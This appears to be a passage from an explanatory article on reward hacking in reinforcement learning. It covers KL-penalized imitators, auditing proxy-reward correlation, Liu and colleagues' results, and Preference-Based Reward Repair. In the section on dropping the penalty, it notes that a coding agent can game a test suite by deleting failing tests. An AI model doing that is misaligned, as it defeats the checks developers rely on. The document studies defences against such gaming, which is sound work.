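Silence is simple for reasons other than maximizing reward, so the experiment doesn't test this step of the theory. The researchers also discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because its policy hadn't learned to earn much reward. They didn't measure a true reward, so the only evidence that the teaching got worse is another model's assessment.

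### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues suggest a more cautious imitator as the reference policy. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the demonstrator's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose there are two actions, and three explanations assign the first action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, and the second 0.7, 0.8 and 1. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0 and the second with probability 0.7. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks a person what to do.

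The true explanation stays in the set with high probability if the set is large enough. When it is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Any policy whose KL divergence from the imitator is within some limit is then within the same limit of the demonstrator. The same holds for chi-squared divergence over full histories, because both divergences rise when the reference probabilities fall.

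The drawback is that the program sometimes stops to ask for help. An earlier theorem shows that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so requests become rare. But this imitator is impossible to compute exactly, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. They warn that a handful of models trained in parallel could miss an important explanation.

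### Why drop the penalty?

In October 2024, Cohen and colleagues described all leading language models as reinforcement learners that a KL penalty keeps close to a predictive model. In his 2025 book on RLHF, Lambert still argues that optimizing against a reward model needs some restraint.

The argument is weaker when the reward comes from running tests or checking a final answer. There is no learned reward model whose accuracy depends on staying near its training data, and the aim may be to solve problems that the original model almost never solved. A penalty strong enough to give a guarantee would then block much of the improvement. But a test suite is still a proxy, which a coding agent can exploit by deleting failing tests. Without a penalty, the developer needs some other way to prevent this.

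### Estimating the correlation

A developer who keeps an occupancy penalty has to choose its strength, and the right strength depends on r. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r by measuring the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. The depot, for instance, could have engineers test what some of its engines really yield.

The audited state-action pairs have to be sampled from the reference policy's occupancy measure. A simple method is to run the policy, stop after each step with probability 1 − γ, and audit the last state-action pair. Each run gives one independent sample. Auditing consecutive steps of one run gives less information per step, because neighbouring steps tend to be alike.

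The estimate r̂ is the ordinary correlation in the sample. For a margin of error, Liu and colleagues recommend Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r̂)/(1 − r̂))

For n samples, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). If the depot audited 100 pairs and found a correlation of r = 0.856, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.79 to 0.90. Using the lower end would raise the penalty coefficient by about 18%.

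Liu and colleagues also consider using both ends of the interval as constraints, but the guarantee weakens as r falls, so usually only the lower end matters.

Fisher's interval assumes that the two rewards roughly follow bell curves, and rare states can make it useless. In the earlier example, the imitator finds an exploit once in 10,000 steps and the true correlation is 0.71. An audit of 1,000 samples will probably miss the exploit, and the estimate is then exactly 1, with no margin of error. If the exploit appears once, the estimate drops to about 0.30, so no audit of this size produces an estimate near 0.71. A 95% chance of seeing the exploit at least once requires about 30,000 samples.

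Auditing the highest proxy scores separately, then weighting them by how often they occur, would find this kind of error sooner, but it would miss a pair that has an ordinary proxy score and a very low true reward.

### Choosing r without audits

When r is unknown, Liu and colleagues propose choosing the policy whose largest regret over all possible values of r is smallest. A policy's regret at a given r is the gap between its worst-case return and the best worst-case return any policy could achieve at that r.

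This would avoid relying on a single value of r, but it gives up some protection. At a low r, the best worst case may be close to zero, which the reference policy achieves by definition. A policy that minimizes the largest regret may do worse than the reference policy at a low r in exchange for doing better at a high r. Liu and colleagues leave this method for future work.

They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, starting with a moderate r of around 0.3 to 0.4. This comes from the traffic and tomato environments, and their results elsewhere don't support it. The table gives the true return of their max-min policies.

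| Environment | Reference policy | r = 0.3 | r = 0.4 | Value of r they selected | True return at that value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −750 | −733 | 0.3 | −750 |
| Tomato grid | 5.96 | 7.68 | 8.24 | 0.4 | 8.24 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −19.3 | −19.2 | 0.7 | −11.0 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −118.3 | −113.5 | 0.9 | −48.2 |

With a moderate r, the pandemic and glucose policies did much worse than the reference policy. The pandemic policy trained at r = 0.3 had a worst case of about −70,000 standard deviations. In theory, this shouldn't happen, because a low r only adds caution and the reference policy always has a worst case of zero. Training had failed to find a policy that scored as well as a copy of the reference.

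The selected policies also have negative worst-case returns, from −1.4 in the tomato grid to −268 in traffic, so none is guaranteed to be an improvement. Liu and colleagues say they selected the r with the best worst-case return, but in the tomato grid they used r = 0.4, with a worst case of −1.37, when r = 0.2 had a worst case of −0.72. The policy trained at 0.4 did spend less time on unfamiliar pairs. They tuned r in these experiments, so the chosen values aren't estimates of the actual correlation.

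### Repairing the proxy

A designer who can pay people to judge behaviour could use them to correct the proxy, which removes the need for a correlation or a divergence penalty. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* develops this approach under the name Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). It adds a learned correction to the proxy:

repaired reward = proxy reward + correction

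The correction starts at zero. In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the current repaired reward, pairs its runs with runs of the reference policy, and collects judgments of which run in each pair is better. It then refits the correction to all the judgments so far.

If the proxy prefers a parked car to ordinary driving and a person disagrees, there are two ways to fix the ranking. We can lower the reward for parking or raise the reward for ordinary driving. PBRR favours the first, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a proxy that overrates something. It minimizes

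preference error + λ₁ × A + λ₂ × B

A is the average squared correction on pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly. It discourages unnecessary changes. B is the average squared correction on the preferred run in pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly. It pushes the correction onto the worse run. The weights on both terms shrink over time, so the method can still learn to raise rewards if the answers require it.

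Theorem 4.3 of the paper gives a condition under which this works. If the policy stays the same from one round to the next, it earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. The theorem needs several strong assumptions:

- People compare every possible run of the trained policy with every possible run of the reference policy, and they never make mistakes.
- They prefer the run with less regret, which here means the total amount by which its actions fall short of the best available ones.
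- The repaired reward agrees with all their answers, and the policy is optimal for it.

If the policy earned less true reward than the reference policy, its average regret would be higher, so people would prefer the reference run in at least one pair. The policy's run in that pair would also need to have more regret under the repaired reward. That is impossible, because the policy is optimal for the repaired reward and so its runs have no regret under it. The policy must therefore earn at least as much true reward as the reference policy.

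Regret matters here because luck doesn't affect it. If people judged runs by their total reward, an unlucky run of the optimal policy could earn less than a lucky run of the reference policy under both rewards, and there would be no contradiction.

According to Corollary 4.5, the repaired reward isn't hackable relative to the reference policy, in the sense of Definition 4.2. But the argument covers only the policy that people compared, so another policy that ties with it under the repaired reward could still be worse. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing.

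The experiments used the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato environments, with three training runs for each method. A simulated judge made noisy choices based on total true reward, so the theorem's assumptions about preferences didn't hold. PBRR still beat the reference policy in all four environments. After two rounds of corrections, it did much better than every alternative except in traffic, where it matched a method that learns a reward from scratch.

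PBRR also did better than training on the original proxy with the best divergence penalties from Laidlaw and colleagues. PBRR had an advantage in that comparison because the penalized policy received no feedback, but the result shows that feedback can make up for a weak reference policy. The reference policy in the tomato grid had learned to water only some of the tomatoes, and PBRR still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was a randomly initialized network. For PBRR, the reference policy mainly has to provide a useful contrast with whatever the trained policy is doing wrong.

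The repaired reward can still fail under more optimization. Longer training gave equal or better results in the traffic and pandemic environments, but performance in the glucose environment eventually got worse. Real feedback would also be harder to collect than simulated feedback, because a doctor would have to compare two complete glucose runs of 5,760 steps each to give one answer.
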